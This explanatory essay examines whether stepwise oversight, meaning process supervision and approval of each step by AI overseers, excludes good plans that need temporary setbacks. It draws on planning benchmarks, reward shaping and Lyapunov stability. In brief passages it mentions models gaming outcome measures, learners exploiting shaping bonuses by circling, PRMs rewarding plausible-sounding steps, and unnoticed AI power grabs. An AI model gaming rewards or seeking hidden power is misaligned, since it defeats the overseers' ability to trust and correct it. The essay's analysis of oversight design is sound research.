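# Oversight that demands progress at every step, and the good plans it may rule out

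## What does it mean to demand progress at every step?

Stepwise oversight means judging each step of a long piece of work as well as, or instead of, the finished result. Managers supervise staff this way, teachers mark algebra this way, and AI developers now apply it to language models, both in training and while the models carry out tasks. An overseer who looks at every step can catch errors early and stop a harmful action before it happens. But some good plans make things worse before they make them better, and an overseer who insists that every step look like progress may never let them start.

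How many good plans this kind of oversight rules out depends on what "look like progress" means. Writers on stepwise oversight use such phrases for at least four different demands, and only one of them rules out temporary setbacks as such.

### The basic terms

Suppose a program passes all 100 of its automated tests. Its owners want a new feature that the old storage module cannot support, so an AI coding agent replaces the module. Now 40 tests fail because other parts of the program still use the old data format. As the agent converts those parts, the number of passing tests rises from 60 back to 100. The agent then adds the feature.

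The state is the situation at a given moment, here the code as it stands. A step is the action that the overseer judges at one time, which could be one edited line or the replacement of a whole module. The overseer can be a person, a model or a fixed procedure. A plan is a sequence of steps, and its horizon is the number of steps in it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to a language model working on a mathematics problem. There, the state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and each new line is a step.

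A progress measure is any score of how far along the task is, such as the number of passing tests. A setback is a step after which that measure is lower than before, and a detour is a run of steps that contains a setback or an abandoned attempt and still leads to the goal. Replacing the module is a setback because 40 fewer tests pass, and it becomes part of a detour when the agent goes on to convert the rest of the program. Step size affects whether there is a setback. If the overseer looks only once, when the agent hands in the finished rewrite, the whole rewrite is one step, and there is no setback because the count is 100 both before and after it.

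A value function gives the expected final result from a given state under a particular policy, or way of continuing. In symbols, V(s) = E[R | s, π], where R is the final result and π is the policy. Suppose R is 1 if the feature ships with all 100 tests passing and 0 otherwise. With the same 60 tests passing, the half-converted program might have a value of 0.8 if the agent that planned the rewrite continues the work, and 0.2 if a newcomer who never saw the plan takes over.

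Outcome supervision trains a learner with feedback on the final result alone, while process supervision gives feedback on the individual steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) formalizes this by assigning a reward r_h to every step h. The learner sees each r_h under process supervision but only their total under outcome supervision. Under this definition, the two have the same goal and differ only in how much information the learner gets. So process supervision does not by itself forbid setbacks, and whether it does depends on what the overseer scores each step for.

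### Four tests that a step might have to pass

Under the measured-progress test, a step passes if it doesn't lower the progress measure. A stricter version requires the measure to rise, so it also fails steps that leave it unchanged, such as reading the documentation. Replacing the storage module fails both versions because it lowers the count from 100 to 60. A setback is by definition a step that lowers the measure, so this test forbids all setbacks. The other tests can reject a setback, but only for some further reason.

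The validity test checks whether the step is correct in itself. In a proof, that means the new line follows from the earlier ones. The new storage module passes if it meets its specification, and the 40 failures don't count against it because they come from code the agent hasn't converted yet. Outside mathematics, though, someone has to decide what standard a step must meet to be correct. An overseer who includes "breaks no existing test" in that standard has reintroduced the measured-progress test.

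A step can be valid without looking like progress. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports the labelling rules that OpenAI gave to the people who graded its models' solutions. A step counted as "neutral" if it was appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and as "positive" only if it also moved towards the solution. Early in the project, some solutions got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps that were sensible but not very useful. A step can also make progress without being valid. Setlur and colleagues point out that a model may need to write repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the right answer.

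Legibility is how easily a given checker can follow a step and the reason for it, so the legibility test depends on the checker and the explanation as much as on the step. A reviewer who receives the new module as 3,000 lines of code with no comment will probably send it back. The same reviewer might accept the same code with a note listing the 40 tests that will fail and when they will pass again. Legible steps can still be wrong. Process reward models (PRMs) are trained to score the steps of a partial solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a PRM rewards steps for looking plausible, the model in training may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

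Under the forecast test, a step passes if the overseer expects it to improve the final result. Suppose the overseer gives the feature a 0.5 chance of success if the agent keeps patching the old module, and a 0.8 chance once the new module is in place. The replacement then passes, even though it breaks 40 tests. Another overseer, who doubts that the agent will ever finish the conversion, puts the second chance at 0.3 and rejects the replacement. The two overseers agree about the code and the number of broken tests, but disagree about what will happen next. If the second overseer's forecast is wrong, the test rules out a good plan.

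Researchers mix these tests up, partly because "process reward model" covers more than one of them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the name for models that judge whether a step is correct, but notes that other researchers use it for something closer to a value function. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for example, the score is the probability that the final answer will be right, given the steps so far. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) says the literature often blurs the distinction.

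Whether steps are labelled by forecasting success or by judging correctness makes a practical difference. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) labelled the same set of about 860,000 samples in both ways. For the forecasts, a model finished the solution repeatedly from a given step, and the label depended on whether it reached the right answer. For the judgements, a large language model assessed directly whether each step was correct. Process reward models (PRMs) trained on the two sets of labels did about equally well at choosing the best of eight solutions (65.9% against 65.3% correct). At locating the first wrong step, the PRM trained on forecasts scored 40.1 out of 100, and the one trained on judgements scored 46.5. The forecasts did worse here because a capable model can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail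 after a right step, so later success is a noisy sign that a step is correct.

Even with the forecast test, it is possible to confuse a state that looks promising with a step that improved it. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which a search program compares next lines for two partial solutions. One line lowers its solution's chance of success by 0.05, and the other raises its solution's chance by 0.20. A program that ranks by chance of success alone can still keep the harmful line, because its solution started with a higher chance. Setlur and colleagues propose scoring each line by how much it changes the chance of success.

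### Blocking a step and scoring it

A stepwise veto blocks any step that fails the overseer's check, while a stepwise reward lets the step go ahead and gives it a score for later use in training or selection. If the overseer vetoes any fall in the test count, the rewrite stops at the replacement of the module. If the overseer instead gives a reward equal to each change in the count, the replacement loses 40 points and the conversion regains them. Such rewards always add up to the last count minus the first, so a detour carries no net penalty. The rewrite also earns no net reward, because the count ends at 100, where it began. The agent would have scored as much by leaving the program alone, unless the overseer adds a test for the new feature or rewards it separately.

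Other rewards are harsher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives one form as r_t = log q_t, where q_t is the PRM's probability that step t is correct. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so no later step can make up for an earlier loss. A step scored at 0.9 receives a reward of about −0.1, a step scored at 0.01 receives about −4.6, and the penalty grows without limit as the score approaches zero. A very low score is therefore effectively a veto. Myopic optimisation, which reinforces each step only by its own immediate reward, can have a similar effect even with the milder scheme, because replacing the module incurs the loss of 40 and gets no credit for the later gain.

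The timing of the judgment also matters. Approval during use decides whether a step goes ahead now. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent works this way by default on several subscription plans. An automated check looks at each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over the approvals. The check vetoes individual steps for harm rather than lack of progress. Its stated purpose gives no reason to block a step that breaks 40 tests in a local copy of a program, which is easy to undo.

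In the same announcement, rejection rates differ with the size of the step. Users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action and 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. Most single requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and Anthropic suspects that many users approve them by reflex, so the difference doesn't show that people judge plans more severely on their merits.

Feedback during training changes what the model will propose in future, and the overseer need not carry out or block anything. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a scheme in which the overseer freezes a small share of proposed steps before execution, rates how reasonable each one looks, and trains the model on the ratings. If an overseer vetoes the software rewrite during use, people can still debate the rejected proposal, but they never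 see it if training has taught the agent not to propose rewrites.

### Where the idea came from

An early statement is *Approval directed agents* (2014), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He imagined an agent, Arthur, that chooses each action by estimating how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate it after considering it at length. Hugh is meant to give the higher rating to whichever action he expects to have better consequences. This is the forecast test, and it leaves room for setbacks. Christiano conceded a different weakness. An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits the decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when they aren't. Because Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, Christiano proposed strengthening him with more time, computers, assistants and hindsight.

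Christiano hoped this approach would make failures milder. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur does lacklustre work and people notice, whereas an agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal of its own works against its users and has a motive to conceal it. Christiano also wanted to avoid locking in design mistakes, since an overseer can approve corrections to the agent itself. The first concern he listed was whether, without an extremely powerful overseer, an agent like Arthur would be as useful as a goal-directed one. He described himself as cautiously optimistic.

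Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, built a programme on this idea. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun, argues for building systems from subtasks that humans can understand and supervising the reasoning steps directly. The paper's examples include an AI that advises a business. Developers could train it towards decisions that look good in hindsight, based on returns, or train it to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools. Ought's proposal combines the legibility test with the forecast test.

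Stuhlmüller and Byun expected process supervision to have two benefits. First, it works where outcome data are missing or arrive decades late, as with long-range forecasts and government policy. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes, but they trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before its deployment because they understood its modules and its plan. Second, a system not trained on outcome measures has no incentive to game them. But Ought granted that training the whole system on results could almost always do better on any one metric.

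Anthropic also supported this approach in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), hoping that human experts would continue to understand what AI systems do, because each step would need a justification, and that systems would not be rewarded for succeeding in inscrutable ways. An excellent step would therefore earn no reward if it was inscrutable. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that labelling each step gave better results as well as safety advantages, at least in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, were more balanced, recommending outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of the result exists and process feedback elsewhere.

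Byrnes is much more pessimistic. He accepts that the scheme he describes would avoid rewarding an AI for small, unnoticed grabs for power. But he thinks that once AI is capable enough for safety to matter most, the scheme could weaken it so much that it achieves nothing significant. He ties this to his expectation that such systems will learn somewhat as human brains do, and allows that it may not hold for language models.

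### The question, stated precisely

A demand for progress at every step can exclude good plans, and which ones it excludes depends on the test for progress. The loss is the best expected final result among all available plans minus the best expected final result among plans whose every step passes the test. If some permitted plan does just as well as the best excluded one, the loss is zero even though the test excludes good plans.

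In the software rewrite, the harm a veto does depends on the agent's alternatives. The agent could build the new storage module beside the old one, convert the program piece by piece, and delete the old module only when all 100 tests pass without it. The number of passing tests never falls, so even a veto based on measured progress adds at most some duplicated work. If the two modules cannot run side by side, and no other route avoids the drop, the same veto prevents the owners from getting their feature. They have to weigh that loss against the benefit of stopping bad plans, since a botched edit can also take the count from 100 to 60.

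## Which good plans does such a demand exclude?

With only three toy blocks, one can build a problem in which every solution must undo some progress along the way. The problem is set in the blocks world, which planning researchers have studied since the early 1970s. An agent moves one block at a time, taking it from the top of a stack and putting it on another block or on the table.

### Three blocks and two goals

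In the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The agent has two goals, A on B and B on C, so the finished tower is A, B, C from top to bottom. If progress is measured by the number of goals met, it starts at 0.

The agent has three possible moves. Putting C on the table or on B leaves the count at 0. Putting B on C raises it to 1, so an overseer who demands a rise at every step will accept only that move. All three blocks then form one stack, with B on C on A. A should end up on top but is now at the bottom. Only B is free to move, and moving it would undo the goal just met, so the agent has no permitted move left.

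If an overseer demands only that the count not fall, the agent can still reach the goal. It puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, and the count runs 0, 0, 1, 2. No solution is shorter, so this milder rule does not force the agent to take extra steps here, while the stricter one makes the goal impossible to reach.

If the blocks start in a single stack, B on C on A, one goal is already met. The shortest solution takes four moves: B to the table, C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The number of goals met runs 1, 0, 0, 1, 2. Moving B to the table is the only legal first move, so every solution begins with a drop and both rules exclude it.

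An agent can also get into this position while obeying the milder rule, because putting B on C too early never lowers the count. Without a veto, that mistake adds two moves, since the agent can reverse any move in the blocks world. The veto forbids the reversal, so the mistake becomes permanent.

A veto can exclude a plan that a competent planner would find almost at once. Sussman's anomaly, for example, is easy to solve with the right algorithm. Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, showed that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast on all large cases. But they traced the difficulty to choosing between actions that might each help with several goals.

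### Solved parts that have to move

Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, gave the general condition. A set of subgoals is serializable if the agent can achieve them in some order without having to undo one it already achieved. The two block goals are serializable from the original position, as long as the agent takes C off A before it puts B on C, but they are not serializable from the single stack.

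Korf thought the trouble in the blocks world came from the choice of goals. If the agent is also given the goal "C on the table" and works from the bottom of the tower upwards, it never has to undo anything it has finished. In the single stack, B already rests on C, but that doesn't count as finished because C is not yet on the table.

Rubik's Cube is a harder case. According to Korf, all the published ways of solving it disturb parts that are already right, at least temporarily. He worked mainly with the small version of the cube, which has eight pieces and 3,674,160 positions. A solver can't simply add one correct piece after another, because each turn moves four pieces. The last turn of any solution therefore puts four pieces into place at once, and just before it exactly four are right. So a cube with six pieces right has to drop back to four before it is solved.

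The number of pieces in place is also a poor guide to how much work remains. Korf used a computer to find the true distance from every position to the solved cube, then compared it with four plausible progress measures, including this count and the number of neighbouring pairs that fit together. The average position is 8.76 turns from the goal. For nearly every score on all four measures, the average distance was within 10% of that. The only significant exceptions were positions that scored as almost solved, and those were further away than average. An overseer watching any of these scores would learn almost nothing about whether the solver was getting closer.

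A path without setbacks exists in principle. Korf noted that a solver never has to undo a turn that brings it one turn closer to the goal, but he could identify such turns only by brute-force search or with an exhaustive table. His practical remedy was to store sequences of turns that disturb solved pieces and then restore them, and to treat each sequence as a single step.

### How common are such problems?

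The best evidence comes from the test problems that researchers use to compare planning programs. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, analysed 30 domains, including all the domains from the first four international planning competitions. A domain is a family of problems with the same kinds of action, such as delivering packages by truck and plane.

Hoffmann's main measure was more sophisticated than counting goals. He scored each state by the number of steps the agent would still need if no step ever undid anything, so a setback is a step that raises the score. The four-move blocks solution has no setbacks by this measure. Its scores run 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, because the score already includes the steps needed to uncover A while B and C sit on top of it.

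A plateau is a connected group of states with the same score. If the agent can't get from a plateau to a better score without first passing through a worse one, the plateau is a local minimum. If it can, but needs more than one step from some states on the plateau, Hoffmann calls the plateau a bench. A state's exit distance is the number of steps to the nearest state with the same score that is one step from a better score. A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal.

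A demand for improvement at every step can trap an agent in a local minimum or on a bench, while a ban on setbacks traps it only in a local minimum. The 30 domains divide as follows.

| What the domain contains, under Hoffmann's measure | Number of domains | Examples | Worst case under a ban on setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No local minima | 13 | Package delivery, simple lifts, Towers of Hanoi | The agent can still reach the goal |
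| Local minima with a fixed limit on exit distance | 4 | Satellites, machine scheduling, refuelling aircraft | The ban blocks a detour of limited length |
| Local minima with no limit on exit distance | 7 | A robot arm stacking blocks, trucks that need drivers | The ban blocks a detour that can be arbitrarily long |
| Dead ends that the measure fails to detect | 6 | Freecell, transport with limited fuel, airport traffic | The ban can permit a step that makes the goal unreachable |

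In three of the four domains with limited detours, the exit distance is at most 2, 4 and 5 steps, respectively. In the fourth, Hoffmann proved a limit of 31 but could not construct a case above 15.

The stricter demand, that every step improve the score, does far worse. Only one of the 30 domains always offers such a step, and it is a trivial touring problem in which the agent can move directly between any two places. In the Towers of Hanoi, an optimal plan never moves a disc away from its final position, so a ban on setbacks does no harm. But the stretches without visible gain grow exponentially with the number of discs, and the stricter demand would stop the agent in the first of them.

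Undetected dead ends are a different failure, in which the overseer approves too much. In one transport domain, each drive uses fuel that can't be replaced. Hoffmann's measure ignores what actions use up, so the score can still look good after the vehicle has burned the fuel it needed for the last delivery.

The score can also get worse when nothing has gone wrong. In another of Hoffmann's examples, a van carries two parcels for two customers. A one-way road leads from the van's position to each customer, and a long two-way road, say of ten stretches, connects the customers. The score starts at 4, for two drives and two unloadings, because it is calculated as if the van could take both one-way roads from its starting point. Once the van reaches either customer, the score rises to 12, for ten stretches to drive and two parcels to unload. The van had no better first move, and the score got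 worse because the first estimate was too low. An overseer who vetoed the drive would prevent both deliveries.

The size of a step also matters, as it did in the software rewrite. If the agent moves each block directly to its new place, the blocks world has no local minima under Hoffmann's measure. If a robot arm has to pick the block up in one step and put it down in another, local minima appear, and some have no limit on their exit distance. For example, to rebuild a tall stack on top of a new block, the arm must first take the whole stack apart, which worsens the score. Hoffmann wasn't sure whether there was a general lesson in this.

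Researchers wrote these domains to test planners and did not draw them at random from real work, so the table doesn't show that 13 in 30 real tasks are safe under a ban on setbacks. Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, also found that many benchmark domains are provably easy when the agent has only one goal to reach, which suggests that the collection leans toward easy problems. However, Hoffmann's results describe the worst case, so a single awkward problem can put a whole domain in a lower row.

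Hoffmann's measure is NP-hard to compute, so real overseers will usually have a cruder one. If they only count goals met, delivering one more package can take 12 steps, most of them without visible gain, and in the blocks world the number of steps has no limit. Hoffmann also tested a quick approximation of his measure by sampling states and checking whether every route from them to the goal included a setback. In 11 of the 13 domains without local minima, he found almost no such states. But they made up as much as 62.4% of the sample in a domain where a robot carries keys through a grid of locked rooms, and nearly all of it in the larger Towers of Hanoi puzzles. The exact measure never requires a setback in either domain, so the approximation created these.

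Engineers can sometimes design a system to avoid this problem. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2011) describes Burton, a controller for the main engine system of NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft. Burton chose one action at a time, which worked because its designers gave it a safe order for its goals and required every action to be reversible. Brafman and Domshlak add that many real-world problems are not serializable, meaning that they have no such order. Even when a safe order exists, finding it can be hard, and knowing it doesn't always make the problem easy.

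### How far ahead the overseer has to look

An overseer can demand progress and still tolerate setbacks by asking for progress less often. FF, a planner that Hoffmann helped to develop, works this way. *The FF Planning System* (2011) describes its search method, enforced hill-climbing. From the current state, FF examines every state it can reach in one step, then in two steps, and so on, until it finds one with a strictly better score. It adds the whole path to that state to its plan, even if the states along the way score worse, and starts again from there.

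This search, applied to the single stack of blocks with the number of goals met as the measure, continues past the counts of 0, 0 and 1 until it reaches 2, then accepts all four moves together. From the original Sussman position, it produces a plan of five moves where three would do, because it immediately finds that putting B on C raises the count, commits to that move, and then needs the four-move repair. FF still finishes the tower, which an agent that needs the count to rise at every step never does.

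A longer exit distance means much more searching, because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every extra step. In the package domain, Hoffmann's measure requires FF to look at most 2 steps ahead, while counting delivered packages could require 12. If there were ten options at each step, there would be a hundred possible sequences of 2 steps and a trillion of 12.

Enforced hill-climbing always finds a solution if the task has no dead ends. From any state that isn't a dead end, some path leads to the goal, and the goal has the best possible score, so the search must eventually find an improvement. But FF never removes a path from the plan after adding it, so it can reach a dead end and be unable to back out. *The FF Planning System* proves that deciding whether a task has dead ends is as hard as planning itself, so checking for them in advance isn't an easy solution.

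When the search fails, FF throws away the whole plan and switches to greedy best-first search. This method keeps a list of the states it has found and always explores the one that looks closest to the goal, so it can go back to a branch it had left. FF's developers also tried random restarts, but these did no better than the first attempt, apparently because the tasks on which FF failed were full of dead ends. FF can discard a plan because it has not yet carried out any of it, but an agent that has already burned the fuel cannot start over in this way.

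In *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2021), Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues spaced out the judgments in another way. They trained a neural network to propose states three or four steps ahead and used a second network to score those states, leaving the steps between them unscored. This method clearly outperformed similar searches that moved one step at a time on Rubik's Cube, proofs of inequalities and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a careless push can jam a box permanently. They suspect that the spacing helps because errors in the scores can outweigh the small difference between neighbouring states, but matter less over longer distances.

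### Stepping stones and steps

Overseers can also lose good plans through how they choose which attempts to build on. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this with neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. Their program let each network drive for a fixed time, scored the result, and bred new networks from the high scorers. One version scored networks by how close the robot finished to the goal. A second ignored the goal and rewarded novelty, measured by how far the robot's final position was from those reached by other networks. A third selected networks at random.

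In a maze of medium difficulty, rewarding nearness to the goal and rewarding novelty both succeeded in all 40 runs, but rewarding nearness took about three times as many trials on average (56,334 against 18,274). Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. The hard maze had dead-end corridors that came close to the goal. There, rewarding novelty succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding nearness succeeded in only 3, no better than random selection, which succeeded in 4.

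Scoring robots by their distance to the goal failed because a robot stuck in a dead end near the goal outscores one that has learned the first part of the longer route that gets there. The program then breeds from the stuck robot and discards the more promising one. Distance also hides useful differences, since two robots on opposite sides of the goal can get the same score. When Lehman and Stanley kept the distance score but rewarded unusual values instead of good ones, the program solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

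Rewarding novelty worked poorly when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, because robots could then always end up somewhere new by wandering off into the open. It succeeded in 5 runs of 100, and rewarding nearness succeeded in 2, which is not a significant difference. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley propose that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". The maze results show that this can happen, but they are little evidence that it happens with most ambitious objectives, because Lehman and Stanley built the hard maze to be misleading, and in the medium one nearness always worked in the end.

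Lehman and Stanley introduce the idea with the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person has to push their fingers further in first, which is a setback inside a plan, like moving B to the table. In their maze experiments, the stepping stones were instead whole networks that failed to reach the goal but had descendants that succeeded. The program scored each robot only at the end of its run, so even under the nearness score a robot could turn away from the goal halfway without penalty.

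A search may therefore have to go through attempts that look bad, even when the plan it finally finds has no setback. The successful robots, for example, typically drove straight through the maze. Conversely, a planner can find the four-move blocks solution without a failed attempt, even though that solution begins by undoing a goal already achieved.

A stepwise veto on a working agent applies to the steps of a plan, such as replacing the storage module in the software rewrite. Training also affects stepping stones, because the scores decide which attempts shape the next version of the model. The harm from failure also differs. A failed network in the maze only used up a little computing time, but if the coding agent stops halfway through its rewrite, the owners have a program with 40 failing tests.

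## Can a better measure of progress remove the problem?

When the agent takes B off the single stack of blocks, the number of goals met falls from one to zero, but the number of moves it still needs also falls, from four to three. The move is a setback by the first measure and progress by the second, so an overseer might hope to get rid of setbacks by choosing a better measure.

### The ideal measure

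The best candidate is the optimal value function, written V\*. It gives the expected final result from a state if the agent acts optimally from then on.

Suppose that every action has a predictable effect and the only reward comes at the end. V\*(s) is then the best final result that the agent can still reach from state s, which means that

V\*(s) = the highest V\*(next state) among the available actions.

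An action that achieves this maximum leaves V\* unchanged, and every other action lowers it. An optimal plan contains only actions that achieve the maximum, so V\* stays constant throughout. A rule that V\* must not fall therefore does not rule out any optimal plan. It blocks only steps that make the best result impossible, such as burning the fuel needed for the last delivery.

The stricter rule, which requires the measure to rise at every step, would block every step, because V\* can never rise under these conditions. The milder rule gives the agent no direction in the blocks world. The agent can reach the finished tower from any position, so V\* is the same everywhere, and the agent could shuffle blocks forever without breaking the rule.

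Subtracting one point for each move solves both problems. If the deductions end only when the tower is finished, V\* is minus the number of moves still needed. Along the four-move solution it goes −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, so even the first move counts as progress. However, requiring V\* to rise at every step now permits only the shortest solutions.

V\* also assumes that whoever continues the work does so perfectly. In the software rewrite, the half-converted program might have a V\* close to 1 even if the newcomer who takes over will probably fail. An overseer who relied on V\* could approve a detour that the actual agent can't complete.

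### Good decisions with bad luck

When outcomes depend partly on chance, V\* can fall even after the best possible decision. Suppose the coding agent's best option is to upgrade a library, and the upgrade is equally likely to leave the project with a success chance of 1.0 or 0.6. V\* is 0.8 before the upgrade, and half the time it drops to 0.6 afterward.

When reward comes only at the end, the average of V\* over the possible outcomes of an optimal action equals V\* before the action. If the action can turn out better than expected, it must also be able to turn out worse. An overseer who demands that no possible outcome lower V\* would therefore rule out any plan that involves a real gamble, even if that plan is the best one.

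*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a simulated agent that crosses a grid to the opposite corner and loses one point per step. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves in a random direction. Since each attempt brings it about 0.8 squares closer on average, one estimate of V\* is minus the distance divided by 0.8. From eight squares away, the estimate is −10. If the agent heads for the goal but slips one square backwards, the estimate falls to −11.25.

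The remedy is to judge the decision before its outcome is known. The overseer can average V\* over an action's possible outcomes, add any immediate reward, and compare the total with V\* for the present state. The total equals the present V\* if the action is optimal and is lower otherwise. An overseer who approves actions in advance can apply this test, but one who grades the agent by the state it reached will sometimes penalise a correct decision.

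### Why the ideal measure is hard to get

If each move carries a penalty, anyone who knows V\* can solve the task by taking the best available action at each step. Computing V\* is therefore at least as hard as solving the task, apart from the work of comparing actions. In the blocks world, V\* would give the shortest plan, which Gupta and Nau showed is NP-hard to find. Without the penalty, V\* still shows whether the goal can be reached from a given state, and working that out for every state means solving the planning problem.

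Small tasks are an exception. Korf's table of true distances for the small Rubik's Cube is an ideal measure, but an overseer with such a table would hardly need the agent to plan, since the table gives the next move. For most work, overseers have to estimate V\*, and an estimate can fall at a step where the true value does not.

### Repaying a setback

An overseer can base rewards on a rough measure of progress without discouraging detours. In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a method called potential-based reward shaping. Shaping means adding rewards along the way to help a learner find good behaviour sooner.

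Careless shaping can change what the learner tries to do. Klassen gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, a move forward earns a net 2 points and a move back still loses only 1. The bicycle can then earn more by going round in circles than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning program for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

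Ng, Harada and Russell's solution takes back the bonus when the agent retreats. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which can come from any progress measure. Each step then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay. If γ is 1, later rewards count in full.

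For a plan that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms of the sum remain. If the potential is zero wherever a plan can end, the total is −Φ(s₀). All plans from the same starting state receive this amount, so the shaping can't change which of them is best. This also holds when outcomes are random, because the total is the same for every sequence of outcomes. Klassen adds that near-optimal behaviour stays near-optimal.

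For the single stack of blocks, let γ be 1 and let Φ be minus the number of unmet goals, so Φ is zero for the finished tower.

| Move | Goals met afterwards | Shaping reward | Total so far | Moves still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | | 0 | 4 |
| B to the table | 0 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| C to the table | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| B onto C | 1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| A onto B | 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The third move makes up for the setback. A clumsy ten-move solution would also total +1, so the incentive to finish quickly has to come from the task's own reward.

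In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that the condition about the end also applies when a time limit cuts an attempt short. Otherwise, an agent in the original Sussman position could put B on C too early, wait for the time limit and keep the point.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee applies to a learner that adds up its rewards over the whole plan. If an overseer uses the same Φ to veto moves, it rejects the first move in the table, which scores −1, and the agent can't go on to make up the loss.

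The theorem holds even if the designer assigns the potentials Φ at random, because they cancel and leave the best plan unchanged. A negative shaping reward is therefore no evidence that a step is bad, and a veto based on such a Φ would block steps arbitrarily.

A myopic learner also loses the guarantee. In the original Sussman position, it puts B on C because that scores +1 immediately, while the correct move, putting C on the table, scores 0. Undoing the mistake scores −1, so if the rules let the learner do nothing and score 0, it will do nothing forever.

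The ideal measure, V\*, is the exception. If Φ is V\*, the sum of the task's reward and the shaping reward averages zero for an optimal action and less than zero for any other. A learner that knew these averages could choose correctly by looking only one step ahead, and an overseer could safely veto any action with a negative average.

Learning the averages can still be slow. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent on a 25-by-25 grid with V\* as the potential. The agent started with the same guess for the value of every action and corrected its guesses with experience. When the starting guess was −1 or 1, it had not converged on a good route after 100,000 training steps. A guess of −1 is so low that the first mediocre action the agent tries looks better than all the untried ones, while a guess of 1 makes it try everything. The agent learned much faster when the starting guess was at or close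 to zero.

Discounting can also make individual rewards misleading. With γ = 0.99, a step that raises Φ from 50 to 50.3 earns 0.99 × 50.3 − 50, or about −0.2. The learner's total is still correct, but an overseer who vetoed every step with a negative reward would block this improvement. Müller and Kudenko show that under any continuous positive measure, a small enough improvement earns a negative reward. Under negative measures, small losses can earn a positive one.

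### Measures that fall only on average

Control engineers face a similar problem when they need to prove that a machine will settle into a desired state. Their standard method, published by Aleksandr Lyapunov in 1892, uses a measure that is zero in the desired state and positive everywhere else. If a suitable measure falls at every step, the machine must approach the desired state. A setback is therefore a rise in the measure.

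Ahmadi and Parrilo (2008), in *Non-monotonic Lyapunov Functions for Stability of Discrete Time Nonlinear and Switched Systems*, asked why the measure has to fall every time if it only needs to reach zero eventually. They proved that a weaker condition is enough. If V_k is the measure at step k, it requires that

τ(V_{k+2} − V_k) + (V_{k+1} − V_k) < 0

for some fixed weight τ that is not negative. With τ = 0, this is Lyapunov's original demand. With a larger τ, the measure may rise in one step if it falls far enough over two. The sum can only be negative if at least one of the next two values is lower than the present one. From any point, the system therefore soon reaches a lower value, then a lower one still, and the condition also limits how far the measure can rise in between.

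In one of Ahmadi and Parrilo's examples, a single number x changes by a fixed rule. The rule multiplies x by 0.4 if its size is 9 or more, by 0.75 from 7 up to 9, by 1.5 from 6 up to 7, and by 0.5 below 6. Starting from 20, x goes to 8, 6, 9 and 3.6, then halves at every step. Its distance from zero rises once, from 6 to 9, so a ban on setbacks would rule out this system even though it is stable. The system satisfies their condition with τ = 1.5.

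They also showed that whenever a measure satisfies the weaker condition, one can build a more complex measure that always falls. In this case, it is

W = 2.5 × (size of x now) + 1.5 × (size of x after the next step).

Along the same path, W takes the values 62, 29, 28.5, 27.9 and 11.7. It falls even when x rises from 6 to 9, because its value at x = 9 already reflects the coming drop to 3.6.

The same construction works for the blocks if the overseer knows the four-move plan. The number of unmet goals runs 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, so the overseer has to look four moves ahead to find a lower number than at the start. A suitable W is three times the current number of unmet goals plus twice the number after each of the next three moves. W runs 13, 12, 8, 3, 0, so it falls with every move.

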